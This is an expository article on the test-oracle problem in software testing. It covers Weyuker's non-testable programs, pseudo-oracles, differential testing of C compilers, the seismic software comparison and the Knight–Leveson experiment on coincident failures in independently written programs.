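# The test-oracle problem and pseudo-oracles in software testing

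## What is a test oracle, and which programs lack one?

A test oracle is any procedure, person or program that determines whether an observed output is correct. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one. Computers can generate millions of test inputs, but for many programs nobody knows what the right outputs are, or checking them is impractical. Testers of such programs use substitutes. An early one was the pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently to meet the same specification (the statement of what the program should do), so that the tester can compare the two outputs.

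Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate the problem with a function that returns true for leap years. Suppose a tester runs it on 1900 and it returns false. That is correct, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. But to know this, the tester needs a source, such as the calendar rule or an older version of the program. Such a source is easy to find for leap years, but may not exist for a program that forecasts river levels or searches for the cheapest airline schedule. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, say the problem is still a major bottleneck in automated testing. They add that it matters more as people without expertise come to rely on AI-generated code they cannot reliably check.

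Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), trace the term "test oracle" to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). In 1981, Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking test output, such as tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of the requirements. Howden assumed that testing requires such a mechanism. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker named this the *oracle assumption*, the belief that the tester can routinely tell whether an output is correct. Weyuker complained that researchers put nearly all their effort into choosing good inputs and took the checking of outputs for granted.

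Almost thirty years later, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) reexamined the mathematical theory of testing in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* and found that it still relied implicitly on the same assumption. Theorists had proved that some ways of choosing tests are better than others, but those comparisons hold only if the oracle stays the same throughout.

### Soundness and completeness

Barr and colleagues define an oracle in terms of *test activities*, which include both what a tester does to a system (typing an input, changing a setting, resetting it) and what the tester observes in response (an output, the running time, the power the machine draws). If TA is the set of all sequences of test activities, an oracle D is a partial function from TA to {true, false}. It accepts some sequences, rejects others, and may give no verdict on the rest. For a program that squares its input, D could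 accept the sequence "input i, output o" when o = i² and reject it otherwise. A looser version, the probabilistic oracle, returns a number between 0 and 1.

To say how good an oracle is, one needs something to compare it with. The *ground truth* is the right answer itself, whether or not anyone knows it. Barr and colleagues represent it as an imaginary oracle, G, that gives the right verdict on every sequence. They concede that nobody can know G except in trivial cases, but it lets them define two properties:

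- D is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that whatever the oracle accepts is correct.
- D is *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that the oracle accepts whatever is correct.

An oracle that is not sound sometimes accepts a wrong output, which is a *missed fault*. An oracle that is not complete sometimes rejects a correct output, which is a *false alarm*, or else gives no verdict on it. (On a strict reading of the formula, silence about a correct output breaks completeness just as a rejection does.)

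An oracle can easily have one property without the other. One that accepts everything is complete, and one that rejects everything is sound. Staats and colleagues had published essentially the same two definitions four years earlier. They point out that an older formal framework by the theorist John Gourlay allowed an oracle that always returns true, because it did not require oracles to be able to find faults.

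Real oracles raise false alarms when they are too precise. In an example from Staats and colleagues, the expected output is 1⅓ and the program prints 1.3334. The oracle rejects this output even though it is accurate enough for the program's users. Oracles often miss faults because they check only some of a program's outputs, so they cannot detect errors in the others or in values that the program has stored but not yet used. For this reason, Staats and colleagues judge that practical oracles are rarely sound.

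They give a small program to show how much this matters. In each round of a loop, the program reads a whole number between −49 and 50 and should output the number from the round before, starting with 0. By mistake, it stores double the number it read. If the tester runs all 100 possible one-round tests, an oracle that checks only the output passes every one, because the first output is 0 regardless of what the program has stored. An oracle that also checks the stored number is certain to catch the fault. If the tester instead runs a single two-round test with random inputs, the output-only oracle has a 99% chance of catching the fault, since it misses it only when the first input is 0. The oracle that also checks the stored number has a 99.99% chance. Whether 100 one-round tests are better than one two-round test therefore depends on the oracle.

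### Weyuker's non-testable programs

Weyuker calls a program *non-testable* if no oracle exists, or if one is possible in theory but working out the correct output is too difficult in practice. The second condition depends partly on the tester's money and time. The same program may be non-testable for a small firm but testable for a laboratory with a supercomputer and a year to do the work.

Three classes of program lack a test oracle. One consists of programs written to find an answer nobody knows, such as simulations and searches for large prime numbers. In *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, Patel and Hierons (2018) add machine learning algorithms to this class, because people build them to discover things they do not yet know.

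Other programs produce more output than anyone can check. A clerk might take two minutes to verify each line of a large company's payroll, but there are two hundred thousand lines.

The remaining class consists of programs whose tester misunderstands what they should do. A tester who believes that every fourth year is a leap year will report a fault when a leap-year function correctly returns false for 1900, and will pass a function that contains the same mistake. Unlike someone testing a search for primes, this tester reaches verdicts quickly, but judges the output against a different specification from the one the programmer used, and neither of them has noticed. More tests of the same kind will not reveal the mismatch unless someone disputes a rejected output.

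Weyuker thought that testers in these situations still know something about the correct output. One of the paper's examples is a company comptroller (the officer in charge of the accounts) who could not have given the correct figure but knew that $300 was wrong. Weyuker calls such a check a *partial oracle*. In the terms above, the comptroller's judgement may well be complete, since no correct figure for a large company would be anywhere near $300, but it is far from sound, because any wrong figure of a believable size would pass.

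Barr and colleagues use "partial oracle" differently, for an oracle that can judge outputs for some inputs but not others. A printed table of the squares of 1 to 100 is partial in this sense, because it shows whether any output in its range is right or wrong but is useless for 101. The comptroller, by contrast, can check any month's accounts but can only rule figures out, which fits Weyuker's sense of the term. From here on, "partial oracle" has Weyuker's meaning of a check that can show some outputs to be wrong without identifying the right one.

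Weyuker also considered what happens when the oracle itself is mistaken. If it accepts a wrong output, the fault reaches users along with a favourable test report. If it rejects a correct output, programmers look for a fault that does not exist, and they may break a working program by trying to correct it.

### Simplified data and known-answer tests

A tester who lacks an oracle can try the program on easier inputs. A program for base-10 logarithms has to handle any positive number, but the tester can run it on 10, 100 and 1,000, where the answers are 1, 2 and 3. Weyuker calls this testing on simplified data. A *known-answer test* uses an input whose right answer the tester knows in advance. Often the tester knows the answer because they used it to construct the input. For example, they can test a program that finds prime factors by multiplying two primes and giving it the product.

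When a program produces too much output to check, a tester can simplify in a different way, by shrinking the problem. Weyuker describes a baseball program with 3,628,800 orderings to go through (10!, the number of ways to arrange ten things in a row), which is more than anyone will read. With only four things to arrange, there are 24 orderings (4!), which the tester can write out by hand and compare with the program's output.

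But the tester wants to know whether the program works on the full problem, and 24 correct orderings are weak evidence about 3,628,800. Unless testers try every input, they always have to generalize from the cases they tried. Simplified data makes this less reliable, because the tester deliberately leaves out the cases that are hard to check, and programs also tend to fail on those cases. For example, a counter that can hold 24 may overflow before it reaches three million, and a list of 24 orderings may fit in memory when the full list does not.

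Weyuker's other example is a program that computes the thousandth digit of π. A tester can compare the program's first few digits with a reference book, and a match shows that the method is roughly right. But rounding errors damage the last digits first, so a program that carries too few digits through its intermediate steps will get the early digits right and the later ones wrong.

A more recent case comes from cryptography. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, and engineers have long checked implementations with known-answer tests, which are lists of messages and their correct fingerprints. The US standards institute NIST was already publishing known answers for an encryption standard in 1977. In January 2011 the designers of Keccak, the function that became the SHA-3 standard, submitted an updated version of their code to NIST's competition. The update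 contained a fault that spread into the programming languages Python and PHP and received a public vulnerability number only in 2022.

According to the software company Red Hat's description in Vulners' *RH:CVE 2022 37454*, an entry in a vulnerability database, the fault arises only when a program feeds in the message, or takes out the result, in pieces, and a piece is at least 4,294,967,096 bytes long (200 bytes short of 2³², or about four gigabytes). A known-answer test on any ordinary message passes, and so does one that handles a huge message in a single step. The answers in the test lists were all correct, but none of the inputs triggered the fault. An attacker who reaches it may be able to run arbitrary code.

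Known-answer tests are still useful. They catch gross errors with little effort, and a failure on one is about as clear a sign of a fault as a tester can get. A pass is evidence about inputs that resemble the test inputs, and the tester has to argue separately that the inputs of interest resemble them.

### Is "non-testable" too strong?

Some testers reject the idea of an oracle behind Weyuker's term. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Kaner calls an oracle that simply tells the tester whether a program passed a myth. Kaner defines an oracle more loosely as a tool that helps the tester decide. Like any rule of thumb, it sometimes leads to the wrong decision.

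The testing consultant Doug Hoffman argued at a conference in 1998 that comparing a program's behaviour with the expected result can pass a faulty program or fail a correct one. A test of 2+2 may return the expected 4 but take ten hours, in which case the program is plainly broken. A tester may also expect a printer to produce a page within a minute and record a failure when the page was correctly queued behind a long document from another computer. Hoffman thought both errors were inevitable, because nobody can write down the full state that a computer should be in after a test. For example, the test may have leaked memory, deleted a file or sent an unauthorised email.

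Kaner adds that even a full description would not help much. The file documenting one Hewlett-Packard printer's diagnostics has 8,506 lines and covers 176 commands. Each command a tester runs also changes the machine's state, so the next command examines a slightly different state.

If this is right, no program has an oracle in the strict sense. "Non-testable" then describes all software and does not help distinguish one program from another.

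The objection holds against anyone who thinks that some programs have perfect oracles. It is weaker against Weyuker, whose conditions concern how hard it is to judge an output. Someone testing an addition routine may overlook leaked memory but can tell whether 4 is the right sum. The two programs differ, though only in degree, because someone testing a program that searches for the cheapest airline schedule cannot tell whether its answer is right. Kaner and Weyuker also agree more than their terms suggest. Kaner credits Weyuker with overturning the older view that good testing means comparing output with a known result, and quotes Weyuker's remark that it is unusual for an oracle "to be pragmatically attainable or even to exist".

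The term "non-testable" is still unfortunate, since it suggests that testing such a program is pointless. Weyuker did not advise giving up testing. She called for better techniques that work without an oracle, and for testers to record honestly how they chose their test data, how far they met their own criteria, which data they used, what the program produced, and how they decided that the results were acceptable. When there was no oracle, readers of a test report need the last item most, because it shows what a "pass" meant. Later researchers have mostly used the term in this milder sense. Patel and Hierons use "non-testable system" and "oracle problem" interchangeably for situations in which applying an oracle is infeasible.

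Kaner (2016) later decided, when reviewing the design of a testing course, that fallibility was the wrong thing to stress about oracles, since every tool an engineer uses is fallible. Oracles differ from other tools in that each checks only one or a few aspects of a program's behaviour. A tester can therefore learn that the program did not fail in those respects, but never that it passed. In other words, practical oracles are not sound, so it is more useful to ask which faults a substitute will miss.

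### The substitutes

Barr and colleagues surveyed 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 assume that a formal specification exists. Another 245 derive an oracle from something else, such as an earlier version of the program, and 76 rely on obvious faults. Only 56 deal with saving human labour when no automatic oracle is available.

Testers have several main substitutes for an oracle. With a pseudo-oracle, the tester compares the program's outputs with those of an independently written program, a practice Weyuker referred to as dual coding. *Differential testing* extends the idea to any set of programs meant to do the same thing. The tester runs them all on the same inputs and investigates disagreements. With a partial oracle, the tester rejects impossible or implausible outputs, as the comptroller did. A *metamorphic relation* must hold between the outputs of two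 or more related runs. For instance, if every road runs both ways, a route planner should give the same shortest distance from A to B as from B to A. An *implicit oracle* needs no specification because it detects behavior that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash. A person or, more recently, a language model can also judge the outputs, though both make mistakes. Some programs can also produce a *certificate*, which is extra output, such as a proof, that a much simpler program can check.

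These methods require different things from the tester, which is easy to overlook when they all give the same verdict, "pass". Mughal and Bilal recommend asking what one would cite to defend any oracle's verdict, such as a written rule, another program's output or somebody's opinion. They reviewed 83 studies of oracles that language models write or act as. Just over half of these oracles reach a verdict without any specification, so they can be used almost anywhere, but testers have little to cite when someone disputes the result.

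Patel and Hierons excluded specification-based methods from their survey of 137 papers, arguing that a program with an oracle problem has no specification to use. That is often true, but it does not follow from Weyuker's definition. For example, "find the largest prime below n" specifies the right answer exactly, yet for a large enough n it gives the tester no way to know whether the program's output is correct.

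### Programs that analyse other programs

That gap between defining an answer and knowing it is widest for *analysis tools*, programs whose output is a claim about another program or model, such as a warning that a line of code may divide by zero. Engineers use these tools to decide whether other systems can be trusted, so an undetected fault in a tool casts doubt on every system they approved with it.

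A *verifier* is an analysis tool that reports whether a stated property holds for every allowed input of a system. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for neural network verifiers, in which each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A typical network classifies handwritten digits. The property might be that, for one image, no change of at most a small amount ε to the pixels makes the network output a different digit.

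The property is either true or false, and a verifier that reports "holds" is right exactly when the property is true. But the images are 28 pixels square, and even if each of the 784 pixels can change by only one shade of grey up or down, there are up to 3⁷⁸⁴ altered images, a number with 375 digits. Nobody can try them all, which is why people write verifiers. The verifier belongs to Weyuker's first class, programs written to find the answer.

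The competition's organisers award 10 points for a correct result and deduct 150 for an incorrect one, although Ladner and colleagues say that the ground truth for a problem is generally not known beforehand. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must prove it with a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, and the organisers run the network on that input to check. The verdict "holds" usually comes with no such evidence, so if every tool in the competition wrongly gives it, no disagreement arises and the error goes unnoticed. When no existing tool can find a counterexample, it is hard to tell whether a claim to have verified the property is sound, which *SoundnessBench* (2024) identifies as a crucial limitation of the usual benchmarks for such verifiers.

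Just as a sound oracle never accepts a wrong output, a sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A fault that makes a verifier report a false property as proved is a *soundness bug*.

An *interpretability method* is an analysis tool that describes what inside a neural network produces its behaviour. Training, rather than a programmer, produces the network's inner workings, in the form of millions or billions of numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. A method might find that one component detects pictures of borzois (a breed of dog), or that another copies the previous word.

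A verifier's user knows what a correct verdict would be but has no way to find it. In the notation of the oracle definitions, G is defined but nobody knows its value. With an interpretability method, it is not clear that anyone has defined G. Barez and colleagues point out that a label such as "borzoi detector" may reflect the choices of the person who attached it. Researchers can describe the same computation at different levels of detail, and several mechanisms may explain one behaviour and fit all the causal evidence. Interpretability has no widely accepted standards for evaluating its methods, and Barez and colleagues list it as an open question whether explanations of this kind have an objective ground truth.

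Researchers can disagree about how a neural network computes its outputs even when anyone can work out the correct ones. Several teams studied networks trained on the operations of mathematical groups. A group is a set of operations in which combining any two gives another in the set, as a quarter turn of a square followed by a flip gives another symmetry of the square. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained the networks' method using representation theory, which treats the elements of a group as matrices. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. In 2025 Wu and colleagues found both accounts incomplete and offered a broader one that includes both. Barez and colleagues, who review this work, conclude that researchers should treat such explanations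 as the best that current evidence supports.

All three teams could check the networks' answers, but none had a reference for checking an explanation of how the networks arrived at them. Barez and colleagues warn against judging an explanation by whether it makes sense, because a component can have a clear meaning to a human reader without causally affecting what the model goes on to compute. A researcher who accepts an explanation because it makes sense is close to Weyuker's tester with a misconception, who also reaches verdicts quickly and has no reason to doubt them.

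## What can a second, independently written program tell a tester?

Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker proposed the pseudo-oracle in 1981. A second programmer or team independently writes a program for comparison, and the tester runs both programs on the same inputs. If the outputs match, the tester accepts the result. If they differ, someone has to find out why, for example by tracing both calculations to the first step where they differ and checking what the specification requires there.

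Writing every program twice is expensive. To reduce the cost, Davis and Weyuker wanted testers to write the second program in a very high-level language. They chose SETL, in which a single line can operate on whole sets of data. They expected a SETL program to need only a quarter to a tenth as much code as the original, and shorter code leaves fewer places for mistakes. The SETL program might run too slowly for customers, but only testers would use it.

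The same idea works on a small scale. The programming newsletter Computer Things describes testing a new, fast multiplication routine by comparing its results with those of ordinary multiplication on random pairs of numbers. The tester can run thousands of these comparisons without working out any products by hand.

### What agreement and disagreement show

Barr and colleagues define the pseudo-oracle formally. Let f₁ and f₂ be two independently produced programs, and let f₁(x) = o₁ and f₂(x) = o₂ be their outputs for the same input x. The oracle accepts if o₁ = o₂. Nothing in this definition refers to the ground truth, so there are four possible cases for each input but only two things the tester can see:

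| What happens on one input | What the tester sees |
|---|---|
| Both programs are right | Agreement |
| One is right and the other is wrong | Disagreement |
| Both are wrong and give different outputs | Disagreement |
| Both are wrong and give the same output | Agreement |

If the specification allows only one right output, a disagreement proves that at least one program is wrong but does not show which. If only the second program, the pseudo-oracle, is wrong, the disagreement is a false alarm about the first. Both may also be wrong, in which case changing one to match the other gives them a shared error that later comparisons will not reveal.

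Agreement between the two programs is good evidence that an answer is right only if they rarely make the same mistake. Suppose each is wrong on 1% of inputs. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on only 0.01% of inputs. Even if they always gave the same wrong output in those cases, only about one agreed answer in 9,800 would be wrong. But if half of the inputs on which one program fails also make the other give the same wrong output, about one agreed answer in 200 is wrong, which is half the error rate of a single program.

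Comparing two programs is also less likely to reveal an error when there are few possible outputs. Two programs that miscalculate a payroll will probably print different wrong totals, but if both answer a yes-or-no question wrongly, they always agree. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) proposes a reliability model for such programs that distinguishes agreement from correctness.

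A pseudo-oracle also cannot reveal a mistake in the specification. If the specification defines every fourth year as a leap year, two careful programmers will both write functions that wrongly return true for 1900.

### Voting among several versions

With three or more versions, a tester can take a vote. Barr and colleagues extend their definition to k versions by counting how many gave the most common output and accepting if that count reaches a threshold t. If t = k, all the versions must agree, and with two versions this is the original pseudo-oracle.

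For a majority vote, they set t to k/2, rounded up. This works when k is odd, but with four versions t is 2, so the oracle accepts a two–two split. With two versions t is 1, so it accepts everything. A strict majority needs more than k/2 matching outputs. The tester must also check that the program under test is in the majority, because the count alone does not show this.

Engineers also use voting in finished systems, a technique called *N-version programming*. As Knight and Leveson describe it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, several versions run in parallel and a voter compares their outputs. If these differ, the system assumes that the majority is right. The aim is to keep the system working despite faults that testing missed.

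In N-version programming, a running system has to act at once on a vote among its versions. If two of three versions give the same wrong output, the system overrules the correct one. A tester who sees the same split can investigate it and find that the minority was right, so the tester misses the fault only if all three versions give the same wrong output. N-version programming therefore depends more heavily than testing does on the versions failing independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested by experiment. Testing also needs only two versions, whereas a running system with two versions has no majority when they disagree.

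### Using a program that already exists

Hatton points out in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* that N independent versions cost about N times as much as one, because there are no economies of scale. Testers can avoid this cost if someone has already written a suitable second program.

The second program is most often an earlier release of the program under test. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, examines this practice at Google, where engineers run two versions of a program on the same input. Barr and colleagues point out that this method assumes the old release was right about everything the two have in common. That is reasonable when programmers have only reorganised the code or made it faster. If they have added a feature, the old release cannot be used to test it. If the requirements have changed, the old release is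 wrong wherever the new requirements apply, and the tester should expect the two to differ.

An earlier release is the least independent second program available, because the new release contains most of the same code. Comparing their outputs can reveal faults introduced since the earlier release, but not faults that both releases share, because those produce the same wrong output in each.

A rival product is usually more independent, since competitors seldom share code. But it may not follow exactly the same specification, in which case some differences in output will reflect different purposes rather than bugs. Products that implement the same published standard come closest to the pseudo-oracles Davis and Weyuker described.

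### Differential testing of compilers

Compilers translate source code into instructions a machine can run. Many teams have written compilers for the programming language C, and all of them are supposed to follow the same standard. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation tested the company's own C compiler by comparing it with others. They generated random C programs, gave each one to several compilers, ran the results and looked for differences. Differential testing as a named technique began with this work.

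Generating the programs was harder than comparing the outputs. A compiler rejects a random string of characters almost immediately, so such a test exercises very little of its code. McKeeman's group built generators at seven levels of quality, from random characters to complete programs that ran and printed their results. The better programs reached the later stages of the compiler, which analyze the code's meaning and translate it.

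When the compilers disagreed on a test program of 500 to 600 lines, the engineers did not know which compiler was right. They used another program to shorten the test by repeatedly deleting a statement or replacing a constant with 1, keeping each change only if the compilers still disagreed. This often took 10,000 or more compilations, but it typically left only a few lines. One of the faults they found involved an expression that divides x by itself unless x is 0, in which case it gives 1. The answer should be 1 for any whole number, so a compiler that gives anything else is wrong. Comparing the compilers had revealed the suspicious case, and shortening it made it simple enough for a person to act as the oracle.

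The technique found new compiler bugs every day the company used it, but most were in the other companies' compilers, which were included only for comparison. For a team that wants to fix its own product, those are false alarms that someone still has to examine. McKeeman also reports that developers disliked the method and argued that no customer would ever write such strange code.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) took the method further with a program generator called Csmith. Each Csmith program ends by printing a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums. If one version printed a different checksum from the rest, they suspected the compiler that had produced it.

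Over three years, Csmith's developers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, for example, mistranslated a short function so that it evaluated 1 > 255 as true. The GCC developers classed 25 of the bugs as serious enough to delay a release. Csmith also found mistranslations caused by faults in the unproved parts of CompCert, a compiler whose developers had mathematically proved much of it correct.

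Yang and colleagues had no ground truth because they could not predict a checksum without running the program. Even so, they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suggest this is because most compiler bugs arise while the compiler is working on its own internal version of the program, which differs greatly between compilers.

This is encouraging, but the researchers acknowledge that the method could not have detected an error that all the compilers made. The finding also covers only the parts of C that Csmith generated, which excluded, among other things, strings and floating-point numbers (the usual computer format for numbers with a fractional part).

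### The seismic software experiment

Much scientific software works mainly with floating-point numbers, and there the results were much worse. *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (Hatton and Roberts, 1994) compared nine commercial packages for processing seismic data. Survey ships send sound into the seabed and record the echoes. The software turns the recordings into a picture of the rock layers, and geologists use this picture to decide where to drill for oil and gas. Nobody can see the rock to check the picture, so these programs are non-testable in Weyuker's sense.

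Over 20 years, competing companies in the oil industry had already independently developed about 15 large packages, all in Fortran and based on the same or similar published mathematics. Hatton (1997), in *The T-Experiments*, explains that commercial secrecy had kept the companies from sharing code the way scientists often do.

All nine packages processed the same recordings with the same 14 published algorithms, in the same order. A 46-page document gave the exact value of every setting. The researchers compared the results after each algorithm, so they could see where the packages began to differ. They also wrote two independent versions of the comparison software.

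After the first step, which only converted the recordings from one number format to another, the packages agreed to within about 0.001%, or six significant figures, the limit of their 32-bit arithmetic. By the fourth comparison point, they differed by around 8%. The difference rose to between 30% and 100% during the steps with the most calculation, fell to about 20% when a later step compressed the data, and returned to around 100% at the point where a geologist would examine the picture. The packages now agreed to only one significant figure, or two at best, but geologists needed three to place a well reliably. On average, the disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code.

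Hatton blames software faults for the spread, and there is good evidence for this. Some results were shifted by one or two positions in time, a typical sign that a program has miscounted its place in a list. The researchers corrected for these shifts before measuring the spread. They also reported several discrepancies to the developers, who found a fault each time, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. Differences between machines cannot explain much of the spread, because an earlier study ran a single package on different computers and found that the results agreed to four figures.

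Faults may not explain all of the disagreement between the programs. The earlier study ran one package on several machines, which kept the order of calculations the same, but nine teams would have ordered theirs differently. Some seismic processing also uses equations that greatly magnify small rounding errors. The results of two fault-free programs could therefore have differed by more than the earlier study suggests.

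The experiment also shows why a tester can't just pick the best package and trust it. One package was consistently poor, but among the others, the one furthest from the rest changed as the processing went on. The differences followed the patterns in the data, so they did not look like random noise. The nine final pictures supported different but believable accounts of the rock, and Hatton estimates that choosing the wrong one could put a $20 million well in the wrong place. Each fault the developers corrected brought the packages' results closer together, but Hatton later conceded that nobody could say whether they were converging on the right answer.

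### Tolerances and multiple right answers

Even the closest results in the seismic experiment did not match exactly. Computers round floating-point numbers, so two correct programs that add the same figures in a different order may produce results that differ in the last digit. If a tester requires o₁ = o₂, almost every comparison will raise a false alarm. Testers therefore usually accept outputs that differ by no more than a tolerance δ.

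A small tolerance δ produces false alarms and a large one hides faults, so the choice should depend on how people will use the output. The geologists needed three significant figures, and a tolerance that accepted agreement to one significant figure would have passed all nine packages. The tolerance should also not be so small that it requires agreement to more digits than the computer can store.

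McKeeman's group avoided rounding differences by printing only a few digits of each number. This method is simple, but it can make almost equal numbers print differently. For example, 2.4999 becomes 2 and 2.5001 becomes 3 when rounded to the nearest whole number.

Tolerances also complicate voting. Suppose three programs output 1.00, 1.04 and 1.08, and the tolerance δ is 0.05. The first agrees with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third disagree, so it is unclear which programs form the majority.

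Sometimes the specification allows very different outputs. If two routes are equally short, one route planner may return the coast road and another the motorway, and both are right. The tester can compare the routes' lengths instead, since every correct planner should give the same length.

C compilers posed the same problem, because the language standard leaves some matters open. It lists 191 situations in which a program has no defined meaning, such as a calculation whose result exceeds the largest number a variable can hold, and 52 in which the compiler may choose among several options. Yang and colleagues designed Csmith to generate only programs whose result does not depend on any of these. A disagreement between compilers therefore pointed to a bug in one of them, but the tests could not cover everything programmers write.

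A disagreement between programs is weaker evidence of a fault when the specification is less exact. The seismic packages disagreed two to seven times as much on algorithms that each company had developed in its own way as they did on the published ones. *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (Wilson, 2021) describes a later comparison of five programs that process sonar echoes from the seafloor. Programs of this kind can differ by more than 5 decibels on the same data, a factor of about three in the strength of the echo. The researchers traced some of the differences to methods of calculation and others to different assumptions about the science. A difference in assumptions is not necessarily a fault in either program, but users need to know about it.

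Allowing a tolerance on the final output doesn't help if a tiny difference has already made two programs take different branches. Suppose a control program must close a valve at 100 degrees, and two versions calculate the temperature as 99.9999 and 100.0001. Both are accurate enough, but one leaves the valve open and the other closes it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that when versions make decisions by comparing numbers of limited precision, nobody can guarantee that their results will agree. A tester who sees the two temperatures can tell that neither program is at fault, but a voter in a running system receives only "open" and "closed".

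## Do independently written programs make independent mistakes?

A tester who compares two programs will miss any error that both of them make. Early supporters of N-version programming expected such errors to be rare if the programmers worked separately. Two early experiments could not detect shared errors because the experimenters assumed that an output was correct whenever both versions agreed on it. Knight and Leveson collected many versions of one program and checked them all against a separate reference to find out how often versions fail together.

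### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The experiment used a simplified anti-missile program from an aerospace company. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and determines whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 true-or-false values, the last of which is the launch decision.

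Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote the program in Pascal without discussing it with one another. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities that an earlier experiment exposed. They also gave every student the same function for comparing rounded numbers, so that harmless rounding differences would not count as failures.

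Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The set was different for each version, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th, "gold" program, which had already run several million tests in the earlier experiment. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 values differed from the gold program's. The gold program could have shared a fault with all 27 versions, but that would only have been further evidence against independence.

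The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Even independent versions will sometimes fail on the same input by chance, so Knight and Leveson calculated how often this should happen. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, and the N versions fail independently, then for one input:

- P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N) is the probability that no version fails.
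- P₁ = P₀p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + P₀p_N/(1 − p_N) is the probability that exactly one fails.
- P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁ is the probability of a *coincident failure*, in which two or more fail.

Given the observed failure rates, the formula predicts about 126 coincident failures in a million inputs, but there were 1,255. This is about 100 standard deviations above the prediction (z = 100.51), and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

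The effect could be strong in individual pairs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 of the million inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures were independent, version 20 should have failed on about 0.3 of the 323 inputs where version 8 failed, but it failed on all 323.

### Shared faults and shared failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more versions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. In exact arithmetic the two comparisons are equivalent, but rounding can give different angles the same cosine. To three decimal places, for instance, the cosines of 0° and 1° are both 1.000.

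Other programmers had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. The points do if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. This made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification.

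Versions that share a fault do not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault made each affected version fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times. Versions can also fail together because of different faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that many coincident failures came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs.

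The 1,255 inputs are those on which at least two versions failed, whether or not their wrong outputs matched. If one version gets only the third of its 241 values wrong and another gets only the ninetieth wrong, both have failed, but a tester comparing them would see two differences. Using the versions as pseudo-oracles for each other could therefore have caught some of these failures.

Comparing the versions' outputs might not have caught many of the failures they shared. Knight and Leveson repeated their voting analysis with a separate majority vote on each of the 241 values, and the results did not change. Since each value is either true or false, this suggests that versions that failed together were usually wrong about at least some of the same values.

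### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

Nobody had copied anyone else's work, so the coincident failures need another explanation. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to explain such failures.

Imagine all the programmers who might have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose version would fail on x. Now choose two versions at random. On a given input, the choice of one has no effect on the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that users might supply gives:

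P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single version, so E[θ]² is the probability that two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is positive unless practically every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely for a real program. Two randomly chosen versions will therefore very probably fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

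Suppose θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. A single version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 0.001² = 0.000001. But both versions can fail only on the hard 1% of inputs, where they fail together with probability 0.1² = 0.01. The true probability is therefore 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, a hundred times higher. The failure of one version is a sign that the input is hard, which raises the chance that the other fails from 0.1% to 10%.

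Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects majority voting. In one of their hypothetical cases, a single version fails about twice in 10,000 runs, and the designers want a system that fails less than once in a billion. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough, but under the model the designers would need 17. On any input where θ is above 0.5, most versions are wrong, so adding more makes a wrong majority more likely.

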